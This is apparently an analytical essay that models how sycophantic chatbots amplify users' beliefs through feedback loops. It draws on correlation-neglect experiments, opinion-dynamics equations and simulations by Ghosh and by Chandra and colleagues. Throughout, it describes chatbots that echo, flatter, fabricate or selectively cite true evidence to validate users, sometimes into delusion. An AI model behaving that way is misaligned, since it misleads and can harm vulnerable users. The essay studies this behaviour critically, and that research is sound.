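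Engineers knowingly use belief propagation on networks with loops, a method called loopy belief propagation. It works well for decoding noisy transmissions, where the loops are typically long and a message has lost most of its influence by the time it returns. A conversation between two parties who echo each other is about the worst case, because the loop is as short as possible and the message may come back stronger than it left. An exact fix for loops requires tracking where each piece of evidence came from.

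### Why a user can't do the subtraction

To subtract an echo, the user has to know how much of the reply is an echo. She knows what she told the chatbot, but she can't tell from the reply what it is based on. Suppose it expresses support worth 0.6. The chatbot could have written the same sentence in three different cases. It could have combined her own 0.4 with 0.2 of new evidence. It might instead have ignored her opinion and found 0.6 of evidence elsewhere, in which case she should add all of it. Or it might have counted her 0.4 twice and used sycophantic phrasing that hid evidence worth 0.2 against the claim, in which case she should become less sure.

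Subtracting by default isn't safe either. If the chatbot has already removed the user's contribution and sends only the new 0.2, subtracting 0.4 again leaves her with −0.2, and she treats mild support as opposition.

Asking the chatbot why it agrees may not show whether its agreement is new evidence. Its explanation is another reply written from the same conversation, and it can list reasons that played no part in its agreement. A citation the user can check is more useful, because the cited work exists independently of her.

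She can also estimate the echo indirectly by asking a neutral version of the question to a chatbot that has not seen her opinion. The answer gives her an estimate of what the chatbot would contribute without her influence, and any extra support in the original reply is probably echo. Brooks came close to doing this with his neutral question to Gemini. The method is rough because the wording of a question can reveal the answer she hopes for, but she doesn't need to know how the chatbot works to use it.

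### The same error inside one brain

A theory in psychiatry uses the same mathematics. In *Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (2013), Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed that the brain combines expectations and sensory evidence by something like belief propagation, with signals passing up and down between levels of processing. In their model, inhibition normally removes from each returning signal whatever the receiving level had sent. If inhibition is too weak, signals reverberate, and weak evidence can produce strong conviction because the person counts an expectation as if the senses had confirmed it, or counts a sensation again as if it had been expected.

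The main behavioural support comes from *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (Jardri, Duverne and colleagues, 2017). People with and without schizophrenia did a task that varied the prior information and the strength of the sensory evidence, and reported how confident they were in their answers. Simple Bayesian inference explained neither group's answers, and a model with some circularity fitted better. The loops that over-count sensory evidence were stronger in the patients and correlated with the severity of symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations.

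Circular inference is still a hypothesis, though a serious one. The researchers inferred the loops from confidence ratings and did not observe them in neural activity, so another model that overweights some of the evidence might explain the same answers. The theory also concerns signals within one person's brain. If it is right, a person whose brain already counts the same evidence more than once may be less able to discount a chatbot's echo, but the confidence task did not test that.

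### How people handle repeated information

In a laboratory guessing task, Enke and Zimmermann (2019, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*) gave students everything they needed for the subtraction. The students estimated how many items were in an imaginary container, and earned more the closer they got. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable signal.

One group saw the four signals directly. The other group saw A's signal and three averages, of A with B, A with C and A with D. Since they knew A's signal, they could work out the other three exactly and arrive at the same answer as the first group. They had to pass a quiz on how the messages were produced before they could start.

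In one task, the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with a mean of 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6 instead. Anyone who simply averaged those messages would answer 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, in the direction predicted by correlation neglect, which is treating related information as if it were independent. Counting an echo as new evidence is an instance of correlation neglect.

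Enke and Zimmermann score each person's neglect from 0, for a correct answer, to 1, for taking the messages entirely at face value. Most people who saw the averages scored near 0 or near 1, so they fall into two groups that a typical score doesn't show. In the original experiment the median was 0.68. We calculate that a person with this score gives A about half the total weight, when it should get a quarter. Tripling the payment made people take longer but didn't reduce the error.

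The effect recurs across versions of the experiment, but its size varies. Enke and Zimmermann report in their online appendix that two later versions with slightly different procedures produced medians of 0.39 and 0.24. The task measures people's best guess, not how sure they are of it, so none of these scores can serve as the echo credit w in the doubling equation.

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) studied the effect of repetition in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*. In their first experiment, 177 students read comments in favour of preserving open space, supposedly from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. Some read one comment, some read three comments from three people, and some read the same three comments attributed to one person. The students then estimated what share of New Jersey homeowners supported the policy.

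| What the students read | Estimated support |
|---|---|
| One comment by one person | 57% |
| Three comments by one person | 66% |
| Three comments by three people | 72% |

Weaver and colleagues report that one person speaking three times had, on average, 90 per cent of the effect of three people. That figure seems to compare the raw ratings, which would be well above zero without any repetition. We calculated from their averages that, measured as an increase over a single comment, Jim's repetition had between 40 and 60 per cent of the effect of three speakers in this experiment, depending on the question. People still gave a lot of weight to hearing from the same man again.

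They attribute the effect to familiarity. An opinion comes to mind more easily after several readings, and people take that ease as a sign that the opinion is common. In another experiment, students who had read three comments were quicker to recognise related words, such as "tree" and "nature", and this speed partly accounted for their higher estimates.

A person can think an opinion is common without holding it. Weaver and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in which Harkins and Petty found that three arguments from one student were no more persuasive than a single argument, but they also cite older work in which people judged statements to be more valid if they had read them before. There is therefore better evidence that repetition makes an opinion sound popular than that repetition from one source changes minds.

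### Don't users know that the chatbot is repeating them?

A sceptic might object that this account treats users as foolish, because someone who types a claim and reads it back seconds later knows where it came from and will give it no weight.

Knowing that a message is a repeat does not always stop people from counting it as new evidence. In another experiment by Weaver and colleagues, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party. Some saw the email three times on the page, apparently because of a software glitch. They estimated that 44 per cent of the party agreed with the writer, compared with 38 per cent among students who saw it once. The difference remained among students who correctly reported that the copies were identical and came from one writer. The effect is small, but a duplicated email is not evidence of additional support.

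People resist repetition when they have other knowledge to draw on. Princeton students knew that opinion on campus was against adding professional schools, and reading one student argue for them three times did not raise their estimates of support. But after five minutes on an unrelated science article, students who had read the three statements put support at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for those who had read one. Weaver and colleagues think the opinion still felt familiar after the students' memory of its source had faded. A user who returns to a chatbot the next day may similarly find an idea familiar without remembering how much of it she supplied. But she might also recognise her own idea more readily than a stranger's, and their experiments always used other people's opinions.

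Enke and Zimmermann offer the sceptic better support. When they reduced the task to two computers and one average, correlation neglect essentially disappeared. A user who hears her own sentence back is in an even simpler situation, so she may well discount a verbatim echo completely. In the doubling equation, w would then be zero and her conviction would not change.

But chatbots rarely return a sentence verbatim. They rephrase it, give it a technical name, draw out consequences and supply examples. Another version of the guessing task still had only two underlying signals, and one message still gave the right answer, but participants now received four messages built from those signals, up from two. The average neglect score rose from about 0.01 to 0.35. The arithmetic was no harder, and the extra messages added no information but made it harder to see that everything came from the same two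 signals.

ChatGPT wrote more than eleven words for every one of Brooks's. This ratio is the best available evidence for the idea that elaboration disguises an echo, since a user can lose track of where an idea came from in that much text. A long reply may also contain true and relevant facts that the user did not know, so she can't simply ignore it and has to work out which parts came from her.

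People neglect the overlap between signals less when their attention is drawn to it. When participants alternated between tasks with independent signals and tasks with overlapping ones, their average neglect on the overlapping tasks fell from 0.54 to 0.29. A chatbot could do something similar by showing the user two answers, one written with her opinion in view and one without it. We don't yet know whether that would make her give an echo less credit. An experiment could find out by returning people's own claims to them verbatim, paraphrased or elaborated, and measuring their conviction each time.

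## Loop gain, saturation and fixed points

Unlike the doubling model, a realistic model of the loop must limit the growth of conviction. Conviction might fade between messages, or there might be a limit to how much one reply can change it. With both effects in the equations, a user can end up neutral or stay at a strong belief, depending on a few parameters.

### Loop gain

Loop gain, G, is how large a small push on belief is after one trip round the loop, relative to its original size. Suppose an article raises a user's log-odds by 0.4. She tells the chatbot, and its reply raises them by another 0.4·G. She passes on that increase as well, the next reply adds 0.4·G², and so on. If G is below 1, the total is

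0.4·(1 + G + G² + …) = 0.4/(1 − G)

The loop therefore multiplies the article's effect by 1/(1 − G). We calculated what this means for a user who started out undecided:

| Loop gain | Multiplier | Final conviction | Trips needed to come within 1% of the total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 98% | 43 |
| 1 or more | No limit | Approaches 100% | Never levels off |

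A loop with a gain below 1 is mathematically stable but can still end in an extreme belief. At a gain of 0.9, one mildly persuasive article takes the user to 98 per cent. Small differences in gain also matter more near 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the multiplier from 2 to 2.2, while raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the multiplier from 10 to 20. We calculated a gain of 0.17 from the simulated conversations of Dohnány and colleagues, which would multiply a push by only 1.2.

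At a gain of exactly 1, every trip adds another 0.4. Above 1, each addition is larger than the one before. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a related condition for people and a language model that learn from each other's reported beliefs. The loop amplifies itself only if the spectral radius of a trust matrix (the size of its largest eigenvalue) exceeds 1.

### Putting a ceiling on influence

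There is only so much enthusiasm a reply can express and only so far that one reply can move a reader. Saturation is the flattening of a response at high input. A simple model with saturation has two equations, where x is the user's conviction in log-odds, y is the chatbot's tendency to validate the claim (0 is neutral), and a dash means the rate of change:

x′ = −x + k_u·tanh(y)

y′ = −y + k_c·tanh(x)

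This is the echo-chamber equation of Baumann and colleagues, applied to two parties in constant contact. Opinions still fade towards neutral, but each direction of influence now has its own strength, with k_u for how strongly the user responds to the chatbot and k_c for how strongly the chatbot responds to the user.

When x and y are small, tanh(x) is almost equal to x. At a fixed point, where nothing changes, this gives x = k_u·y and y = k_c·x, so x = k_u·k_c·x. The product k_u·k_c is the loop gain. If it is below 1, any small leaning fades and the only fixed point is neutral. If it is above 1, neutral is still a fixed point but is unstable, so any small leaning grows. Growth stops because tanh flattens as x and y increase, which limits the push until the fading balances it.

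Suppose both strengths are 1.5, which makes the gain 2.25. The two sides then settle at the same value x, where x = 1.5·tanh(x). They can settle at about 1.29 or −1.29, which correspond to 78 and 22 per cent if we read x as log-odds, so the system is bistable.

A user who starts at 51 per cent with a neutral chatbot ends up at 78 per cent. A user who starts at 95 per cent also ends up at 78 per cent, because conviction that high fades faster than the chatbot can restore it. If the user and the chatbot start on opposite sides, the user ends up on the side of whichever leaned more strongly at the start. We calculated that a user who starts at 1.0 ends at 1.29 if the chatbot starts at −0.5, but at −1.29 if the chatbot starts at −1.5. This result depends on the two strengths being equal.

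The gain determines whether the user's conviction moves away from neutral, but not how far. With k_u = 3 and k_c = 0.5, she settles at 76 per cent. Swapping the two values leaves the gain at 1.5, but she settles at 60 per cent. Her log-odds can never settle above k_u, so a user with k_u = 1.5 can't stay above 82 per cent however sycophantic the chatbot is. Staying at 99 per cent would require a k_u above 4.6. This strong implication follows directly from the assumption that her conviction fades while the chatbot's influence has a ceiling.

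A chatbot that always argued the opposite of the user's view would have a negative k_c. If the user still listens to it, the loop gain is negative and both sides return to neutral. But if the user moves away from whatever it argues, k_u is negative too, so the loop gain is positive, and above the threshold the two move to opposite extremes. Automatic contradiction would therefore be a risky remedy for users who react this way.

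### Self-influence

Self-influence is the effect of a speaker's earlier messages on that same speaker's later ones. To include it, we add s_u·tanh(x) to the user's equation and s_c·tanh(y) to the chatbot's. Near neutral, this cancels part of the fading, so that the user's conviction fades at a rate of 1 − s_u instead of 1. For values of s below 1, the threshold becomes

k_u·k_c > (1 − s_u)·(1 − s_c)

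If neither speaker has any self-influence, the product of the couplings must exceed 1 to sustain a spiral. If both have a self-influence of 0.5, the product need only exceed 0.25. If the user has none but the chatbot has 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. A chatbot that builds on its own earlier praise can thus sustain a spiral even if it and the user affect each other only weakly.

The estimate of 0.17 for the simulated conversations left out self-influence. If self-influence were 0.6 for both speakers, the threshold would be 0.16, and the same two coefficients would be just enough for runaway growth.

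The doubling model is the limiting case. Its user forgets nothing between messages, so nothing opposes the echo and the threshold is zero.

### Sensitivity and memory in the general theory

Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020), in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, worked out the general theory of saturated opinion exchange for any number of parties and options. For two parties with the same parameters and one yes-or-no question, their equation for x reduces to

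x′ = −d·x + u·tanh(α·x + γ·y) + b

Here d is resistance to forming an opinion, u is attention to the exchange, α is self-influence, γ is the other party's influence and b is a constant input from outside. Without outside input (b = 0), opinions form once attention passes u* = d/(α + γ). If d and γ are both 1, the threshold is 1 with α = 0, 0.5 with α = 1 and 0.25 with α = 3.

Bizyaeva and colleagues show that a system near its threshold is so sensitive that a tiny input b can decide which side the parties end up on. Well above the threshold, small inputs hardly matter, and only a large opposing input can switch an opinion that has already formed. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. For a chatbot user, it suggests that the wording of the first few replies could matter a great deal and the same wording a week later very little.

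They also let attention rise as an opinion strengthens, and simulated a single party that influenced itself and had no partner. An input of 0.5 produced a weak opinion and an input of 1 a strong one. They then reversed the input from 1 to −1. The opinion changed sides when attention was capped at 1, but stayed where it was when the cap was 2.5. The attention rule is meant to make a model adaptable, for uses such as robot teams, and the simulation is not evidence about people. But it is consistent with the suspicion that a user who becomes more absorbed as she becomes surer will also become harder to correct.

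### The single-user model of Ghosh and colleagues

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, apply these ideas to sycophantic chatbots. They respond to the Bayesian simulation of Chandra and colleagues, and replace the exchange of individual messages with one equation for the user's log-odds, H. H is positive when the user favours the delusional interpretation of some matter and negative when they favour the objective one.

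The first case is a user who talks to nobody. She switches to the delusional interpretation at a rate r₁ and to the objective one at a rate r₂, so her probability p of holding the delusional view changes at the rate r₁·(1 − p) − r₂·p. If both rates are 0.5 and p starts at 90 per cent, it falls to 65 per cent after one unit of time and 55 per cent after two.

Converting this to log-odds gives

dH/dt = r₁·(1 + e^(−H)) − r₂·(1 + e^H)

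When the rates are equal, the right-hand side simplifies to −2r·sinh(H). The function sinh(H) is close to H when H is small but grows exponentially when H is large, so strong beliefs fade much faster than weak ones.

The chatbot then adds a push of a·H. The gain a is the product of an echo gain, which is how strongly the chatbot mirrors the user's view, and a flattery gain, which is how strongly she responds to being flattered. If either is zero, there is no feedback. The complete equation for equal rates is

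dH/dt = a·H − 2r·sinh(H)

Near neutral, sinh(H) is about H, so the right-hand side is roughly (a − 2r)·H. A small leaning fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it. As a rises past 2r, the neutral point becomes unstable and two stable points split off from it, one on each side. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of the graph. The loop gain is a/(2r).

With r = 0.5 the threshold is at a = 1, and above it conviction settles at the positive solution of a·H = sinh(H). This is 0.76 at a = 1.1, 1.62 at a = 1.5 and 2.18 at a = 2, which correspond to about 68, 84 and 90 per cent. Conviction rises steeply just past the threshold and slowly after that. By our calculation, a user would reach 99 per cent, the level that Chandra and colleagues require for a catastrophic spiral, only at a gain of about 10.8. A loop can therefore be well into its runaway region while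 the user still has some doubt.

The chatbot's push has the same sign as the user's belief, so a user who leans towards the objective view becomes surer of it. The negative solutions are mirror images of the positive ones.

### When the user leans one way

Few people are exactly neutral by nature, so r₁ and r₂ will usually differ. The pitchfork then splits into two separate branches. One state changes smoothly as the parameters change, and the other appears or disappears abruptly where it meets an unstable point, in a saddle-node bifurcation. Ghosh and colleagues show that two stable states require a² > 4·r₁·r₂ and a further condition on the size of the lean.

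One of their plots fixes the gain at 1.5 and r₂ at 0.4 and varies r₁, the propensity towards the delusional view. We followed a user through it:

1. At r₁ = 0.3 she can settle at 7 per cent, and we suppose that she does.
2. As r₁ rises, perhaps because she is isolated or sleeping badly, her conviction climbs to about 29 per cent.
3. At r₁ ≈ 0.55 the sceptical state disappears, and she moves up to about 90 per cent.
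4. If r₁ then falls back to 0.3, she stays at a high level. Even at r₁ = 0, with no propensity towards delusion left, she remains at 84 per cent.

This is severe hysteresis. Removing the cause of the change doesn't undo it as long as the chatbot keeps validating her. This could also reconcile the two positions on vulnerability, since a passing vulnerability could start a spiral that sycophancy then sustains.

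### Noise and the barrier to outside evidence

Ghosh and colleagues next let the chatbot retrieve information from the internet and cite it. This adds a term −k_s·μ to the equation, where μ is the average authenticity of the information and k_s is the weight the user gives it. Authentic information pushes the user towards the objective view. The quality of individual sources varies randomly, which adds noise of strength D.

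With noise, the starting point no longer determines the outcome. The researchers ran 50 simulations that all began close to neutral, and some ended in the delusional state and others in the objective one. They suggest a test based on this result, in which a user opens several independent conversations with slightly different leanings. If the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence across them, it may be sycophantic. This seems sensible, although the user would have to vary the leanings deliberately, since chatbots also give different answers to the same question by chance.

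It helps to picture the equation as a landscape in which belief rolls downhill. The two stable states are valleys with a ridge between them, and noise occasionally knocks a belief over the ridge. (The paper's printed formula for this landscape leaves out a term, (r₂ − r₁)·H, which matters only when the rates differ. The formula for the long-run distribution of beliefs includes it.)

A higher gain deepens the valleys much faster than it raises conviction. We took the noise settings from some of their plots (D = 0.5 and k_s = 0.5), assumed equal rates of 0.5, and used Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for how long a random escape takes. The average escape from the delusional state takes roughly 130 units of time at a gain of 1.5 and roughly 100,000 at a gain of 2. The user's conviction differs by only six percentage points between the two, so it may be a poor guide to how long the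 user will stay in the delusional state.

A steady supply of good evidence can remove the delusional valley altogether. The same three researchers give a formula for this point in a later paper about social networks, *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026). If we drop the network terms and assume equal rates, the evidence term k_s·μ has to exceed

2r·[C·arccosh(C) − √(C² − 1)], where C = a/2r

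For r = 0.5, we calculate:

| Gain a | User settles at | Evidence needed to reverse the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | No barrier |
| 1.1 | 68% | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 97% | 6.6 |
| 10.8 | 99% | 22 |

Evidence just below the barrier has little effect. At a gain of 2, evidence of 0.8 lowers the user's belief from 90 to 84 per cent, and evidence of 0.90 lowers it to about 79 per cent. Evidence of 0.91, just above the barrier, eventually lowers it to 8 per cent. If the evidence then stops, her belief rises only to about 10 per cent, still on the objective side, because the chatbot now validates her doubt.

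These figures apply to evidence that keeps arriving. A single message could also reverse the belief if it took her past neutral at once, which from 90 per cent requires evidence of more than 9 to 1 against the claim. Brooks's sudden change of mind after Gemini's verdict resembles such a jump, but it only weakly supports the model. ChatGPT also withdrew its validation that day, which could have lowered his conviction even if no barrier existed.

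### True evidence, selected to please

A chatbot doesn't need to invent anything to keep a user in the delusional state. Ghosh and colleagues consider a factual chatbot that selects real information to suit whatever the user already thinks. They represent this by making the evidence depend on her belief, μ = −b·H, where b measures how selective the chatbot is. The evidence term then becomes +k_s·b·H, which has the same form as the sycophantic push, and the equation for equal rates is

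dH/dt = (a + k_s·b)·H − 2r·sinh(H)

The selected evidence adds to the gain. With r = 0.5, k_s = 0.5 and b = 1, it contributes 0.5, so the total gain exceeds 1 when echo and flattery contribute more than 0.5.

This also weakens Ghosh and colleagues' advice that users keep their flattery gain low. They describe an informed user as one whose flattery gain is close to zero, but k_s·b doesn't contain that gain. A user who is immune to compliments and trusts well-sourced facts can still pass the threshold if the chatbot is selective enough. For this case, Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking that sources are authentic. That would catch a fabricated citation, but the sources here are genuine by assumption, so the user would have to look for the evidence the chatbot left out.

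### Does a belief fade when left alone?

The threshold in this model exists because the user drifts back towards neutral (or towards her natural leaning, if r₁ and r₂ differ). Bayesian updating doesn't generally include such a drift. A Bayesian who is 90 per cent sure that a theorem is true and hears nothing more about it for a month is still 90 per cent sure. This is a reason to doubt Ghosh and colleagues' claim that the user acts as a rational Bayesian integrator below the threshold.

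The drift is rational when the truth can switch between two states. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić, 2015) derives the best way to update in this case. Its equation contains the same drift, term for term, with the rates at which the world switches in place of r₁ and r₂. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) gives the symmetric version, −2λ·sinh(L), where L is the belief in log-odds and λ is the switching rate.

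If the answer has a 10 per cent chance of switching before the next observation, nobody should go into that observation more than 90 per cent sure of the answer. So the drift makes sense for a question whose answer can change from day to day, such as whether a colleague is angry with you, but not for one with a fixed answer, such as whether a new theory breaks modern encryption.

For a fixed fact, the switching rate is zero and the drift disappears. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues note that belief then has no stationary level. In the chatbot model, the threshold 2r also falls to zero, so any positive gain makes belief grow without limit. A user who counts the chatbot's echo as evidence but otherwise reasons correctly about a fixed fact is therefore less protected against this growth than a forgetful user.

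Real people might still drift for other reasons. Excitement wears off, and friends object. Laboratory work shows that people do discount old evidence, but in tasks where the truth really did switch. Glaze and colleagues asked 48 people to judge which of two triangles had produced a star on a screen. The source switched with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, depending on the block of trials, and nobody told the participants the probability. The switching rates implied by their choices followed the true rates fairly closely (a correlation of 0.72). People can evidently adjust the drift to the question, which suggests that it should be weak for anything they regard as permanent.

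People also differ widely in how quickly they discount evidence. Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis proneness*, gave 90 people a similar task in which the true switching probability was 0.1. The average person behaved as if it were 0.099, but individual values ranged from 0.0003 to 0.412. If r varied that much among chatbot users, the same chatbot could trap one person and leave another unaffected. Participants most prone to psychosis updated less flexibly, and evidence that arrived late in a sequence affected their choices less. However, the study showed people a new piece of evidence every 0.4 seconds, so its numbers may not apply to a conversation that lasts for weeks.

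### Validation without a limit

The push a·H has no upper limit. A user who is 99 per cent confident receives validation more than twice as strong as one who is 90 per cent confident, because their log-odds are 4.60 and 2.20. It seems implausible that a chatbot that has already called a user's idea historic could then validate her twice as strongly. Ghosh and colleagues leave other response functions to future work.

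We replaced a·H with a·tanh(H) to see how much the assumption matters. The threshold doesn't move, since tanh(H) is close to H near neutral, but everything above it does. With r = 0.5, the settled state satisfies cosh(H) = a, and reaching 99 per cent would take a gain of about 50. Removing the drift makes a still larger difference:

| | Validation grows with conviction | Validation has a ceiling |
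|---|---|---|
| Belief drifts back (r = 0.5) | Settles at 68%, 84% and 90% for gains of 1.1, 1.5 and 2 | Settles at 61%, 72% and 79% for the same gains |
| Belief doesn't drift back (r = 0) | Log-odds grow exponentially at any gain above zero | Log-odds grow at a nearly constant rate, at any gain above zero |

The bottom row reproduces the two versions of the echo model, in which a user credits an echo either in proportion to its strength or by a fixed amount. The choice of row matters more than the choice of column because it determines whether conviction ever stops rising.

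### Numbers nobody has measured

Ghosh and colleagues did not fit any of their parameters to data. They chose the gains and rates in their plots to illustrate the different regimes, and their unit of time doesn't correspond to a message or a day. The result that conviction settles at 84 per cent when the gain is 1.5 is therefore a property of the equation, and nobody knows whether a real user and chatbot have a loop gain of 0.5 or 5.

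A record of someone's conviction during a conversation would not be enough to measure the parameters. The echo gain and the flattery gain appear only as a product, so the record can't show whether the chatbot echoes strongly or the user is easily flattered. Near neutral, conviction grows at the rate a − 2r, so a strong echo with fast fading can look the same as a weak echo with slow fading.

Researchers could estimate the drift by measuring people's conviction before and after a few days without the chatbot. They could then vary how strongly the chatbot agrees, keeping the kind of user the same, to show how much of the gain comes from the chatbot. The first measurement is more urgent, because if conviction in a fixed claim doesn't fade without the chatbot, the model has no safe level of sycophancy.

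## A Bayesian user and a sycophantic chatbot

If a user reasons correctly about a fixed fact, her belief doesn't drift back towards neutral between messages, so something else has to limit her conviction. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, honest evidence does this. Their chatbot sometimes flatters the user and sometimes gives her a fair sample of the facts, and her final belief depends on which has more influence.

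The user is Bayesian, meaning that she updates her odds that a claim is true based on how much more likely each reply would be if the claim were true than if it were false. She also remembers everything and does not want to be flattered.

### One round of the simulation

The conversation concerns a single yes-or-no fact. Chandra and colleagues use the example of whether vaccines are safe, and in every run the truth is that they are. Each round has four steps:

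1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief.
2. The chatbot, which doesn't know the answer either, privately collects two pieces of data, which we can think of as the day's headlines. Each points towards safety with probability 3/5 and towards danger with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot chooses a reply. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, so it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it accurately. With probability π it is sycophantic, so it gives whatever report would most increase the user's belief in what she just said, true or not.
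4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Suppose the user says she has doubts about the flu shot. One headline reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and another reports that a child had a severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic chatbot mentions the allergic reaction or claims that the study did find a link.

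In the first version, the user is naive about sycophancy and assumes that every reply is impartial. She therefore treats each reply as a fact that is 1.5 times as likely under one answer as under the other. Each reply moves her log-odds up or down by ln(1.5), or 0.405.

### Results for a naive user

Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50 per cent confidence in the false answer and ran conversations of 100 rounds. They varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 10,000 conversations at each value, and counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer at any point. The user needs twelve more misleading replies than accurate ones to become that sure.

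This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, though a run of unrepresentative headlines occasionally caused it. It was already significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half of the conversations. The beliefs also polarised. In ten sample conversations at π = 0.8, some users quickly became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood.

At π = 1 the chatbot supplies no information about the world. By our calculation, a user whose first statement is false ends up convinced of the falsehood about 74 per cent of the time. The figure is not higher because she is still 40 per cent sure of the truth after the first reply and may voice it next. Chandra and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the effect when they write that the outcome depends on the opinion the user expressed first.

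A chatbot that makes things up could mislead people without any feedback, so the researchers added a control chatbot that fabricates with the same probability π but chooses its fabrication at random, whatever the user has said. The control also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above zero. We calculate that at π = 1 it would lead about 23 per cent of users to the false answer within 100 rounds, compared with 50 per cent for the sycophantic chatbot. The control is the best part of the design because the two chatbots fabricate equally often and differ only in whether the user's statement affects the reply.

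### The tipping point

The average change in belief per round explains why some users learn the truth and others spiral. Let p be the probability that the user assigns to the truth. We derived this average for the naive user as follows.

An impartial reply moves her one step towards the truth with probability 0.6 and one step away with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.2 steps towards it. A sycophantic reply follows whatever she said, so it moves her towards the truth with probability p and away with probability 1 − p, which averages 2p − 1 steps. Weighting the two kinds of reply by how often they occur gives

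average change in log-odds = 0.405 × [0.2(1 − π) + π(2p − 1)]

The first term always pushes towards the truth. The second pushes towards whatever she already believes. They cancel at

p = 0.5 − 0.1(1 − π)/π

This is an unstable fixed point. On average, a user whose belief is above it moves towards the truth, and a user whose belief is below it moves towards the falsehood. At π = 0.5, the fixed point is p = 0.4, which is exactly where one misleading reply takes a user who started at p = 0.5.

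The formula gives a positive probability only if π exceeds 1/6. Below that rate there is no tipping point, and even a user nearly certain of the falsehood moves back towards the truth on average.

The value 1/6 depends on how informative the headlines are, a setting that Chandra and colleagues chose arbitrarily. If each headline points the right way with probability q, the threshold is (2q − 1)/(2q). It rises to 1/3 when q is 0.75 and falls to 1/11 when q is 0.55, but it can't exceed 1/2. A chatbot that is sycophantic more than half the time will therefore keep a convinced user convinced, even if its impartial responses are conclusive.

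In log-odds L, 2p − 1 equals tanh(L/2), so the average follows the version of the loop in which validation has a ceiling and belief doesn't fade, plus a constant push from honest evidence. Past the tipping point, conviction keeps growing towards certainty, eventually by about 0.16 log-odds per round at π = 0.5.

### Spirals below the threshold

At π = 0.1 there is no tipping point, but spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot because individual conversations can differ from the average. Any chatbot can give a user a run of misleading headlines, and a sycophantic one makes it harder to recover from.

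When π = 0.1, the user's belief initially moves towards the truth by an average of 0.18 steps per round. If bad luck lowers it to p = 0.1, she mostly voices the false answer, the chatbot sometimes agrees, and the average falls to 0.10 steps. With an impartial chatbot, it would still be 0.20. With the sycophantic chatbot, beliefs still move towards the truth on average, but more slowly, so more users reach 99 per cent confidence in the false answer before the honest evidence turns them around.

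We calculated the probability that a naive user ever crosses that line in a conversation with no time limit. The real figures are somewhat lower because conversations stop after 100 rounds. The factual chatbot in the last two columns selects true headlines and never fabricates.

| Sycophancy rate π | Fabricating: tipping point | Fabricating: chance of a spiral | Factual: tipping point | Factual: chance of a spiral |
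|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.8% | None | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | None | 3.3% | None | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | p = 0.40 | 31% | p = 0.08 | 6% |
| 1 | p = 0.50 | 50% | p = 0.29 | 15% |

A chatbot that fabricates at random 10 per cent of the time would give 1.3 per cent, so most of the increase from 0.8 to 3.3 per cent comes from the feedback rather than the false information itself.

The count includes anyone who reaches 99 per cent even once. Below the threshold, every such user would eventually recover if she kept talking to the chatbot, whereas at π = 0.5 she would be locked in. At π = 0.1, we estimate that getting back to 50 per cent would take well over 100 rounds on average, which is long enough for her to act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

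Chandra and colleagues suggest that real chatbots have a π of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, based on a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate. Taken literally, it puts current systems well above the threshold, but a benchmark's rate of agreement isn't obviously the same as π, the probability that a chatbot ignores the evidence to please the user.

### A sycophant that never says anything false

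A developer might try to solve the problem by stopping the chatbot from fabricating, for example by making it retrieve and cite real sources. Chandra and colleagues model this with a factual sycophant, which reports one of its two real headlines. When it is being sycophantic, it picks the one that better supports what the user just said.

It can't always find one. When the user voices the truth, at least one headline supports her 84 per cent of the time. When she voices the falsehood, at least one supports her 64 per cent of the time. In our derivation, the average change becomes

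0.405 × [0.2(1 − π) + π(0.96p − 0.28)]

An undecided user moves an average of 0.2 steps towards the truth at every value of π, the same as with an impartial chatbot. She voices each answer equally often, so the two biases from selection cancel. Selection affects the average step only once she leans towards one answer.

The tipping point now exists only if π exceeds about 0.42, and it is much further from where she starts. Even so, at π = 0.1, Chandra and colleagues found significantly more spirals than in the baseline, for the same reason as before.

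Ruling out fabrication still greatly reduces the chance of a spiral, from 31 to 6 per cent at π = 0.5 in our table.

### A user who suspects flattery

The naive user never suspects the chatbot of sycophancy, so the researchers also simulated an informed user. She knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often this one is sycophantic. She starts by treating every value of π between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about the vaccines and about π together.

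Chandra and colleagues describe the reasoning as a hierarchy with four levels. The lowest level is an impartial chatbot, and the second is a naive user who trusts it. The third is a sycophantic chatbot that relies on her trust, and the highest is an informed user who knows about the sycophantic chatbot.

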